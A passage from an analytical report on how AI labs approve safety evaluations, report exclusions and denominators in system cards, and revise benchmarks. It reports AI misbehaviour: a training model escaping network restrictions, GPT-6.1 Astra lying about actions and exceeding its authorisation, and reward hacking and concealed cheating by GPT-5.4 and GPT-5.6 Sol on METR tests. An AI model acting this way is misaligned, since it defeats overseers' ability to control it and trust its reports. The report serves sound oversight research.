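This is of limited help to readers of system cards. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, as The Indian Express notes, so the power to veto a training run does not extend to the card. OpenAI was also still putting the recommendations into practice when it published them.

Two months later, on 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extended the account to later stages. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it moves to outside users. The resulting decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. The word "may" is weaker than the wording of the *Preparedness Framework*, in which the group makes recommendations and the committee provides oversight. It could mean that the group reviews only some decisions, or it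 could be loose drafting in a blog post, so the word is weak evidence of a change.

OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got round its network restrictions on 20 September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the November post.

### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had in July disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Earlier that year OpenAI had hired Dylan Scandinaro, a safety specialist from Anthropic, as Head of Preparedness. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* quotes him as saying that there was a lot to do and not much time to do it.

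PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), citing a memo seen by Wired, reports that OpenAI's safety teams began reporting to Mia Glaese in July, when her role expanded to vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head, reporting to Glaese.

The three-part arrangement of advisers, leaders and board committee could formally survive the loss of a preparedness team, but the advisers still need somebody to run the tests and write up the results. The quality of the evaluation record depends more on who now does that work, and whether they have time to question a convenient exclusion, than on whether a team with the old name exists.

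### Google DeepMind's councils

*All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison on the forum LessWrong, quotes Google DeepMind's rule on approvals. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company draws up a response plan, and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve it. The examples given are Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The rule does not specify which body must review and approve a given plan.

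Under this rule, a result goes to the councils only if it is high enough, and they then approve the response to it. Suppose the alert threshold is 50 per cent on a test of 100 hacking tasks, and a model solves 54. If the test team then removes 10 of the solved tasks because the answers had leaked, the score falls to 44 out of 90, or 49 per cent. The removal may be honest, but no council then has to approve anything. Real thresholds usually involve more judgement than a single score, but when a rule starts with a threshold, the people who settle the numbers influence whether the approvers see them.

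OpenAI's High and Critical levels can work in the same way. So can Anthropic's compulsory external review, which applies only if a model is found to have crossed the threshold for automated research.

### Approvers who also answer for the launch

At Anthropic, the two people who decide whether the risk assessment is adequate also decide on the release. The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, oversees its implementation and is one of the people who receive complaints about breaches. At OpenAI, leadership approves or rejects the safeguards recommended for the company's own products.

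One argument for giving safety approvers a say over the launch is that the company can otherwise ignore a critical memo from them. In the July memo, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote that the company was training models much faster and that release cycles had shortened, which made it harder to coordinate safety work. PYMNTS also quotes him as saying that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* adds that when a safety team is brought in at the end, others have already made many of the decisions that shaped the model.

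The same article gives the counterargument that a separate team can push back against people whose job is to make the model faster and more capable. Anthropic acknowledges in its own policy that safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

An executive who would have to explain a delayed launch has a reason to exclude the 30 disputed scenarios, because doing so lowers the failure rate from 4.5 to 2.0 per cent. Someone not involved in the launch might also exclude them, but would have less at stake. Early involvement in development is compatible with an independent check on the final count, so Chen's argument is not a reason to omit the check.

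OpenAI's vetoes help because one determined objector can stop a training run. But if the "head of safety" in the September guidelines is Jain's post, the July arrangement had that person reporting to a vice president of research, who may hold another veto. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi suggests also giving vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that the veto holders are not all at one level of management.

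It also matters whether people below that level feel able to object. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who then published an open letter to bodies including the board, the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group. They warned that the dismissals could discourage staff from speaking openly about risks, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Even a justified dismissal can make colleagues more cautious, so both could be right.

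Outsiders may also object. OpenAI has arranged for staff from four organisations to work as embedded assessors, but a critic quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) considers their access very narrow.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and models that never launch

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within the scope of its task and its authorisation, or on how it reported its work to users.

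According to a Wall Street Journal interview with Jain, quoted by thezvi, the new model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, in that it was not always honest about which actions it had taken. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. One improvement, according to CBS News, was that it gave up less easily when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within scope.

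The public learned the direction of three changes but not their sizes. Jain's published remarks include no failure rates, no number of scenarios and no indication of the standard required. The description would fit a model that deceived users in 3 per cent of runs or one that did so in 30 per cent.

OpenAI was plainly being cautious when it withheld the model, and a company has an honest reason to publish less about a model that nobody outside it will use. But the test results may still be relevant to later models. OpenAI told the Journal that it hopes to train the same base model further and use it for future GPT-6 models. If one of those passes its tests, a card that covers only the released version will leave out the withheld model's failures, just as the invented company's card left out the early snapshot that failed 30 scam requests.

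If a company publishes system cards only for the models it releases, the cards are also a selected sample. Suppose it tests ten models, releases eight that fail 2 per cent of the time and shelves two that fail 10 per cent of the time. The average failure rate in its cards is 2 per cent, while the average across all the models it tested is 3.6 per cent. The first average is the right one for users, but the second is more useful for judging how often the company's training produces unsafe models.

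Neither company's rules clearly require more. Anthropic includes internal models in its risk reports only if they are in use inside the company and could pose risks of misalignment or automated research well beyond those of earlier models. A model that failed its tests and was never put into use would probably not qualify. OpenAI's September guidelines, as 卜 reports, call for public disclosure of findings from investigations into serious misalignment incidents, but a poor result in a pre-release test may not count as an incident.

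OpenAI has sometimes described failures in models it had not generally released. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is about a model for long tasks that a limited group inside the company was using. These users saw failures that the existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and then restored limited access.

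### Approval of the judgement and of the numbers

Anthropic's policy fits the hypothesis that companies assign someone to approve the risk judgement but not the numbers that support it. The policy requires risk reports to include evaluations and their results, so an executive who approves a report also approves its numbers, in a sense. But the policy does not require anyone to trace those numbers back to the planned scenarios, and it has no rule on excluded items or changed denominators.

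When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it replaced prespecified evaluations with a general requirement to show that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. One reason it gave was that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. This is a fair objection to having directors approve test items, but a weaker one to requiring staff to record every change, because such a record is more useful when tests change often.

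OpenAI fits the hypothesis less well. Its *Preparedness Framework* has leadership decide on safeguards, which is a judgement. The safety-case guidelines come closer to covering the numbers, with unalterable transcripts and auditor access, but they apply to training. At Google DeepMind, the councils approve a response plan after a model reaches a threshold.

The table compares the documents and decisions to which these approval rules apply, together with Anthropic's system card.

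| Document or decision | Who drafts | Who approves | Who can object | Who is told | Rule on system cards, exclusions or denominators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: risk report | Internal specialists | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the Trust if comparison with competitors plays a major role | Staff in comments or reports of breaches; external reviewers, usually after approval | Board and Trust; at least 200 staff in full; the public with redactions | None |
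| Anthropic: system card | Nobody named | Nobody named; the officer approves the deployment decision | Staff, through reports of breaches | The public | None |
| OpenAI: safeguards under the *Preparedness Framework* | Safety Advisory Group recommends | Company leadership | Board committee, which can delay a release together with the full board | Board committee | The approval covers safeguards |
| OpenAI: safety case for training | Training team | Senior leaders in research and safety, and the chief scientist, each with a veto | Author of the dissent report; each approver | Board committee and auditors have access | Unalterable transcripts; the guidelines do not cover deployment |
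| Google DeepMind: response plan | Nobody named in the approval rule | One or more governance councils | The councils, by withholding approval | The councils | The approval covers the response plan |

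## What reporting standards ask for and what published cards disclose

Under the companies' approval rules, almost nobody has to count exclusions. A reporting standard could close that gap because it specifies what a developer should publish about a test, regardless of who approves the document. Researchers and companies have proposed several since 2025, all voluntary.

### STREAM and the number of items

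*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological skills. Its eight authors include staff of METR and SecureBio, which test models, and of the policy institute GovAI. They took comments from 23 experts, some from AI companies.

STREAM has 28 criteria, which cover the threat a test relates to, how the developer built and graded the test, how the testers drew out the model's ability, the model's scores, the comparison with human scores, and the conclusions. An assessor awards a full point, half a point or nothing for each. Only the card counts, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that appear in a benchmark's original paper but not in the card. The score covers only the reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the card describes it thoroughly.

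One criterion gives a card half a point for stating how many unique items the model faced in the reported runs. If those runs included only part of a longer test, the card must also state the length of the original test and how the developer chose the subset, such as at random, to earn a full point.

In the invented test from earlier, 20 of the 400 planned scenarios crashed and reviewers threw out another 30 as invalid. The criterion's heading asks for the number of items the model was assessed on and, if different, the total in the test. On a broad reading, the card would have to give both 350 and 400 and explain the difference. But the detailed rule applies when the "evaluation runs only included a subset" of the items, and the invented team started all 400. The team could argue that its runs included every item and that the criterion doesn't cover later removals. Even on the broad reading,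 the card would have to give a reason for the removals but wouldn't have to disclose that 10 of the 30 invalid scenarios had been failures.

Some of the other criteria would expose selective reporting. The checklist includes the number of runs "conducted", which, read plainly, covers the four passes that a team ran but chose not to publish. A card must also identify the exact model version tested and state whether the developer set its thresholds before or after the run. Another criterion covers notable disagreements over how to interpret the results, which would arguably include any objection from a colleague that dropping the 30 scenarios made the model look safer than it was.

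The checklist has no question about earlier snapshots or abandoned tests. Most of its criteria apply to one test at a time, so an assessor has no entry to mark down for a hazard that nobody tested. McCaslin and colleagues expect the descriptions of threats to help readers notice such gaps, which could work for a reader who already knows which threats to expect.

### Two kinds of evaluation card

Two proposals with nearly the same name are broader. One of them, EvalCards, is a short summary form for any general-purpose model. Dhar and colleagues based it on a review of 68 papers about evaluation reporting. It has fields for the languages and types of input tested, and for the benchmark, metric and prompting method behind each score.

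The language field would have shown that the invented scam test was missing Hindi requests. Dhar and colleagues filled in sample cards from public documents. Their card for OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct lists English as the only tested language and gives a safety score of 80.6, with "N.A." where the metric should be. Their card for Qwen3-4B-Base lists 63 languages, but every safety field is "N.A.", so a reader can't tell whether the developer ran no safety tests or ran some and didn't publish the results.

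Neither sample card has a column for the number of items, removed items or unreported runs. A developer could put them in the footnotes, which allow any further detail. Dhar and colleagues also want developers to provide a form for challenging a claim, publish a timetable for replies, and name the team that must answer, so someone who suspected that a test was missing would at least know whom to ask.

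The second proposal, *Evaluation Cards*, is a working platform that links every published score it gathers to a benchmark, a part of that benchmark and a scoring rule. If a safety test has ten hazard categories and a developer publishes a score for each one except poisoning, a reader could see the omission.

The underlying framework came from a review of 52 papers and has places where exclusions would fit, including one for differences between runs. The platform itself omits decisions that testers make before or during a run, such as pilot runs and changes made midway, and leaves them to preregistration systems, in which testers file their plans before they start. The stated reason is that people would stop using a form that required information with no published trace. That is a reasonable worry about adoption, but exclusions are very often decisions made before or during a run.

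### OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators

Of these documents, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (29 May 2026) comes closest to providing an exclusion log. It describes METR's test of GPT-5.4, which estimated the longest task the model could complete, measured by the time a person would need. The first estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, where the model exploited a flaw in the task or its scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

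OpenAI concludes that readers should be able to see which successes the evaluators disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that decision. If a model refused some tasks, the report should include the number of samples the refusals compromised. OpenAI also wants reports to include the number of attempts and retries. An exclusion log would add the date of each removal and who proposed and approved it.

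The METR case is a good example because the correction made the model look less capable, and therefore less dangerous. A developer would welcome such a correction, so outsiders have more reason to check it. OpenAI also treats broken tasks, whose removal raises a score, as a standard risk. It wants evaluators to explain how they checked for them, although its closing list of details to report does not mention broken tasks by name.

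OpenAI wrote the playbook for outside evaluators, not for its own system cards, and some of the details are subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns". A footnote leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment and a model's propensities (what it tends to do, as opposed to what it can do). The invented test of 400 chances to do harm measures a propensity, so its 30 invalid scenarios would fall outside the playbook's advice.

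| Standard | Tests it applies to | What it requires or recommends | What could still go missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Items in the reported runs; length of the original test and choice of subset; number of runs; exact model version | Results of removed items; earlier snapshots; abandoned tests |
| EvalCards | Tests of general-purpose models | Languages and input types; benchmark, metric and prompting for each score; outside risk assessments | Item counts; removed items; unreported runs |
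| *Evaluation Cards* | Published benchmark results | A path from each score to its benchmark, part and scoring rule; flags for missing settings | Decisions before and during a run |
| OpenAI's playbook | Outside tests of capabilities and safeguards | Disqualified successes, with reasons and effect; samples lost to refusals; attempts and retries | The number of planned items; details withheld for security or confidentiality |

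### Anthropic's advice on safety tests

Anthropic's post *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) gives recommendations on designing, running and reporting tests of propensities. According to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company prioritises three steps: defining what to measure before testing, checking AI graders against human judgement, and reporting statistical uncertainty. It also recommends documenting the test configuration so that others can reproduce the result.

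The first step limits selective exclusions, much like a rule for invalid scenarios that the team sets before grading. Reporting uncertainty helps less because a margin of error doesn't account for exclusions.

Developers documenting a test's configuration have to include the unit they counted. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic fails a model if it gives an inappropriate response at any point in a simulated conversation. Suppose a test has 350 conversations with five replies each, and seven of the conversations include one bad reply. The failure rate is 2.0 per cent of conversations but only 0.4 per cent of replies. Both figures are correct and include every result, but a card that switched from conversations to replies could appear to show a fivefold improvement.

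Anthropic also argues for testing long conversations, since people often extract harmful help gradually. In one of its examples, a user gets help with a romance scam by claiming to help a widowed relative find a financially secure partner. The invented scam company left a test like this out of its card because the grader was unreliable. Anthropic's advice gives a reason to include the test, because long conversations are important, and a reason to leave it out, because the grader should be checked first. The company could have followed both pieces of advice by fixing the grader before launch or by publishing the result with a warning about the grader.

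Ryan reports that Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access, in response to its own incidents. This is a legitimate reason for a gap in coverage, and arguably a responsible one. But a reader comparing two cards would need to know which tests the company had paused, because they could otherwise mistake a shorter list of tests for a better organized one.

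### What comparisons of published documents found

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to assess three company reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three researchers rated every criterion independently, and all three then settled disagreements. They sent the ratings to the companies' safety teams for comment before finalising them.

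At least one of the three reports fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in the tally, but no single test came close to that. The best-reported test in the Claude Opus 4 document fully or partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and the best in the Gemini document met 5 of 19. Results in OpenAI's document varied from 11 of 20 for a test on laboratory protocols to 8 of 22 for long-form questions on biological risk. None of the reports met the other seven criteria, which include providing an example question and specifying what evidence would overturn the report's conclusions.

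Leaving out human expert scores could change a reader's view of the result. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which made it look somewhat better than its predecessors. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. However, the experts had answered a harder version of the virology test, so that part of the comparison favors the model.

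The comparison touches on exclusions only through STREAM's criterion on item counts. It recommends summarising details from a benchmark's original paper, such as the number of questions, as one easy improvement. This suggests that some readers were not told how many questions a benchmark contained, let alone which ones had been excluded.

These are also three of the better reports. Reed and colleagues chose companies that had promised to test for chemical and biological risk, and they note that some others had published no report on their flagship model or had included too little to compare. The three companies wrote their reports before STREAM existed, so the gaps did not breach a standard they had accepted. The results are more than a year old and are not direct evidence about cards from late 2026.

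*Evaluation Cards* has newer and much broader data, with about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. It found that 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. In paired reports, outsiders had reported 16.6 per cent of these settings and developers 0.0 per cent. The median benchmark had 10.7 per cent of the documentation that the project looks for.

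Those figures cover ordinary benchmarks as well as safety tests. The basic settings include the prompt and the sampling options, and a developer could report them all and still leave out 50 results without readers being able to tell. For 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported the score, and this figure is more useful for detecting lost results. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their results differed by more than the project's 5 per cent threshold in 51.9 per cent of cases. Different settings could easily explain much of this, but a second result at least gives outsiders a reason to ask about the first.

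Reporting can be selective even when no items are removed. McCaslin and colleagues list the practice of publishing results only for a model with its safeguards on, citing a 2025 study by Bowen and colleagues of the research organisation FAR.AI. Suppose a model gives harmful help on 1 per cent of requests with its filters running and 30 per cent without them. The lower figure is accurate for ordinary users, but it gives little indication of what happens if someone bypasses the filters. STREAM therefore requires a card to specify which safeguards were active.

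A card could account for all 400 scenarios and still not explain why its results indicate safety. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a LessWrong post from June 2025, argues that companies often leave out this explanation when they publish strong results on dangerous skills, especially on biological threats.

### Missing cards, late cards and recent ones

In spring 2025 the main problem was sometimes that developers released a model without a card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without one, saying it was not a frontier model. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March, labelled as experimental. It published the first model card some weeks later, and until then users could not read how Google had tested the model. Reed and colleagues assessed the version of the card dated 27 June.

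OpenAI now publishes documentation even for some updates between major releases. In its card for the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI explains that it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings available to users, because most use happens there, and tests capabilities at the maximum setting to get an upper limit. Both choices are sensible, but they leave people who use high reasoning settings without a safety figure for those settings, and a longer chain of reasoning could make harmful behaviour either more or less likely. Readers can find this gap in coverage only because OpenAI disclosed the setting it used for safety tests.

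The card for GPT-5.4 Thinking also explains how OpenAI chose its test items. The earlier tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished one model from another, so OpenAI built harder ones around cases its existing models did not yet handle well. OpenAI warns that the error rates therefore do not represent ordinary traffic. The figures for older models come from their latest versions and may differ from those published at launch.

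Choosing items in this way can make a new model look better than the old one even when it isn't. Suppose two models each fail 10 per cent of ordinary requests, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made only from the old model's failures, the old model would fail every item and the new one about a tenth of them. The effect in OpenAI's case is probably much smaller, since successive models from one company tend to share weaknesses. Because the card states how the company selected the items, a reader can allow for the problem.

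The pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist criticised the process described in Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, in which the company ran the same tests on many snapshots during training and used the results to guide further training. The critic sees an unstated rule in this process, which is to keep training until a snapshot passes enough of the tests and then release it. Under such a rule, the released model is guaranteed to pass, whether or not it is safe in the sense the tests were meant to measure.

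A snapshot could pass by chance alone. Suppose a snapshot passes if it fails no more than 4 of 350 scenarios, and every snapshot has a true failure rate of 2 per cent. Each would have about a 17 per cent chance of passing. If the company tested ten and their results were independent, the chance of at least one pass would be roughly 85 per cent. Real snapshots of the same model are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, and training between snapshots may have made the model safer. Anthropic's disclosure that it tested many snapshots made this objection possible, and the number tested and their scores would help a reader judge it.

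### Exclusions that no survey can find

Surveys like these can only rate what a company has published. Suppose two companies each plan 400 scenarios but count only 350 in their results. The first company's card gives both numbers but doesn't explain how the company chose which scenarios to keep. The second company's card describes "a test of 350 scenarios" and doesn't mention the other 50.

Under STREAM's rule, the first company could get half a point, because it disclosed a longer test without saying how it chose the subset. The second company, which hid its exclusions, could get the full point. STREAM requires the extra detail only when the reported runs used part of a longer test, and an assessor who has only the second card can't tell that a longer test existed.

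The scores still have some value. If the second company had used a public benchmark, an assessor could catch it, because anyone can look up how many items the original has. Outsiders can't make that comparison for a private test. For example, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons. Nothing suggests that the company dropped any questions, but outsiders can't know whether it started with 33 or 40.

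Silence would lose most of its advantage if the standard gave the full point only to cards that state how many items the developer removed, or that it removed none. McCaslin and colleagues already come close to this in their model answer, which gives the number of questions as 48 and adds, "Testing runs included all 48 questions." An assessor still couldn't verify that sentence, but a company that wanted to hide removals and get the full point would have to make a statement its staff knew was false, instead of leaving something out.

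Low scores need the same caution, because a company can have a complete internal record and publish little of it. The percentages from these surveys measure disclosure and can't be used to estimate how often developers exclude failures.

### Reasons for withholding test details

Developers have good reasons to keep some details private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power or training. A public card should not include, for example, a full question about enhancing a pathogen together with a model's best answer.

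Publication can also spoil a test by putting its questions into a later model's training data. Reed and colleagues accept this concern but argue that a developer can publish one example, with dangerous parts removed if necessary, and keep the rest private. Under STREAM's similar arrangement for sensitive details, the developer shows them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and the card includes that party's statement about what it saw.

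These reasons apply much less to bare counts. A developer might report that it planned 400 scenarios, lost 20 to crashes and removed 30 as invalid, including 10 failures. These numbers would not help an attacker misuse the model or a competitor work out the training method, and they contain no test items for a later model to learn.

The case for secrecy is stronger for more detailed counts. If a table showed that all 30 poisoning scenarios were invalid, an attacker would learn that the company has no current result for poisoning. This is a small advantage, since the attacker could try the model anyway, but a cautious company might publish only the totals and give the breakdown to an outside reviewer. The number of snapshots tested could also reveal something about a company's training schedule, though the number of scenarios removed from one test would not.

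Developers might also object to the extra work. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that companies usually produce these reports on tight commercial schedules, and designed their criteria so that many could be met in a few sentences. Totals for one finished test can be reported that briefly, particularly if the testing software already counts the items it could not score. Tracing every abandoned test in a large company would take much longer.

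A harder problem is deciding what counts as a run. Testers run a new test many times while they write it, often to check that the environment starts or the grader works. If a company had to report every attempt, readers would learn very little from the enormous total, but if it could leave out practice runs, it could relabel a bad result as practice after seeing it. One solution is to start counting on the date when the team finalizes its plan. In the invented test, the company would not have to report the 60 duplicates removed before that date, but it would have to report the 50 scenarios lost after it.

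## Cases where test sets or scoring rules changed

In the invented test, one decision about 30 scenarios changed the failure rate from 4.5 to 2.0 per cent. Similar decisions have changed some real results by much more. Most documented cases involve capability benchmarks, which measure how well a model does difficult work. Companies use some of these benchmarks to judge how dangerous a model is, although they are not safety tests in the ordinary sense. Testers face the same choices about what to count as they do in safety tests.

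### One model with three time horizons

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR measures task length by how long a skilled person would need, and makes the prediction by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths.

METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task doesn't allow. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it counted such runs.

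| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None published |

When a model cheats, the testers don't learn whether it could have solved the task honestly. Counting the run as either a failure or a success assumes an answer to that question. Discarding the run assumes that the remaining runs are a fair guide to the missing ones, which is similar to the missing-at-random assumption. In this case, discarding such runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. METR therefore had little evidence of where the model's success rate falls to half, and the upper end of the interval reached 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

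The confidence intervals don't account for the choice of scoring rule, and the 11.3-hour and 71-hour estimates each fall outside the other's interval. A reader who saw only the 11.3-hour estimate, with its interval of 5 to 40 hours, would think METR's estimate was much more certain than it was.

METR said that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. The highest is far beyond the range where METR considers its tasks reliable, and the middle one lacks important data. The lowest depends on METR having caught the cheating, since undetected cheating would count as an honest success. METR also believes that the prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

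Disqualifying the reward hacking had roughly halved the estimate for GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest estimate is at least 23 times the lowest. METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the Critical level for self-improvement in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. Relying on this other evidence was wise, because the standard rule gives the lowest, and therefore most reassuring, of the three estimates.

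Cheating is also evidence about how a model behaves. METR listed cheating and concealing misbehaviour among the model's undesirable propensities, in a post that it needed OpenAI's approval to publish. A team that discarded the cheating runs without logging them would lose that evidence along with the capability data.

### Problems that would not run

SWE-bench Verified is a public benchmark of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the code and a description of a fault. Automated tests that the model can't see then check whether its fix works.

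OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* (April 2025) reports that the model scored 54.6 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 problems, which a footnote names, because their solutions could not run on its infrastructure. It says that counting them as failures would lower the score to 52.1 per cent (54.6 × 477/500). If the model had solved all 23, the score would have been 56.7 per cent, a figure OpenAI doesn't give. In a test of a dangerous skill, that higher figure would be the cautious one, because it avoids understating what the model can do.

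Four months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) omitted the same 23 problems and reported 74.9 per cent. This time it did not give the lower score that counts those problems as failures, which works out at 71.5 per cent. The main text attributes the omission to solutions that "did not reliably pass", while the footnote gives a slightly different reason, that the problems "could not run". The main text's wording would include problems that work some of the time, which a team could perhaps have rerun.

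The exclusions don't distort OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4.1, because it omitted the same problems both times. Scores from different companies are harder to compare. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of models, notes on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that Anthropic used 489 problems for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and all 500 for later releases. Epoch AI itself leaves out 16 problems and calculates that this could change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points. It expects a far smaller effect, since at least one earlier run on a public leaderboard had solved 11 of the 16. Excluding the 16 would move GPT-5 Mini's score on that leaderboard from 59.9 to 59.8 per cent.

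Crashes can change a score more on a small, hard test. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, network errors and timeouts affected 8 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems when Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI sent those 8 straight to scoring, which generally marks such answers as wrong. Grok 4's published score was 2 per cent, or one problem solved. If it had also solved those 8, it would have scored 19 per cent. Readers can calculate this difference only because Epoch AI published the number of errors next to the score.

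### Faulty problems in two coding tests

Other exclusions come from audits that find faults in the test itself. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 problems from an older set and remove the faulty ones. Three engineers checked each problem, but many faults remained.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The company chose the ones that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the description didn't. One test, for example, imported a function by a name that the description didn't specify, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for functions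 that the description never mentioned.

OpenAI looked for these faults only among problems that its own model often failed. Like the reviewers in the invented scam test, who reread only the failures, its engineers were unlikely to find tests that passed bad work, so their corrections would mostly raise scores. At least 16.4 per cent of the whole test is faulty (82 problems), but the rate of 59.4 per cent among the audited problems cannot be assumed to hold for the 362 that OpenAI did not audit.

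Leaked answers were also raising scores, even as faulty tests lowered them. OpenAI checked for leaks separately by having GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the test. All three could reproduce details or solutions of some problems, which showed that they had seen those problems in training. OpenAI had already noticed that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

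OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and did not publish corrected ones. To correct a score, outsiders need the model's result on each problem, not just the number of faulty problems. Suppose a model solved 400 of the 500 problems, for a score of 80 per cent. With the 82 faulty problems removed, its score would be 95.7 per cent if it had solved none of them, but 88.3 per cent if it had solved 31.

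OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken (27.4 per cent of the public tasks), and a separate group of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks the filter did not flag, so the true share could be higher.

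This second audit also looked for tests that were too lenient. The engineers chose that as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 per cent for the researchers and agents. The engineers left only 482 tasks unmarked, but the best models were passing about 587 (80.3 per cent), so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 tasks that the engineers considered broken. It may have done so because the tests were lenient, or by guessing hidden requirements or copying answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

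OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and told developers to examine their results carefully, but again did not publish corrected scores. The missing scores matter for safety because OpenAI uses coding benchmarks in decisions under its *Preparedness Framework*, and tests that reject correct work understate a model's skill.

Anthropic used a hard subset of SWE-bench Verified to assess the risk of Claude Opus 4 automating AI research, according to a July 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. A hard subset could contain a higher proportion of broken problems than the full set, since problems look hard when their tests reject correct answers. Whether Anthropic's subset did depends on how many of its problems were among the 82 that OpenAI found to be broken.

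### A corrected test with new scores

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. A human review followed. According to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the new version of 12 June corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. In the easier tiers, it corrected 123 of the 300 problems and removed 5. The changes affected 147 of the 350 problems, or 42 per cent.

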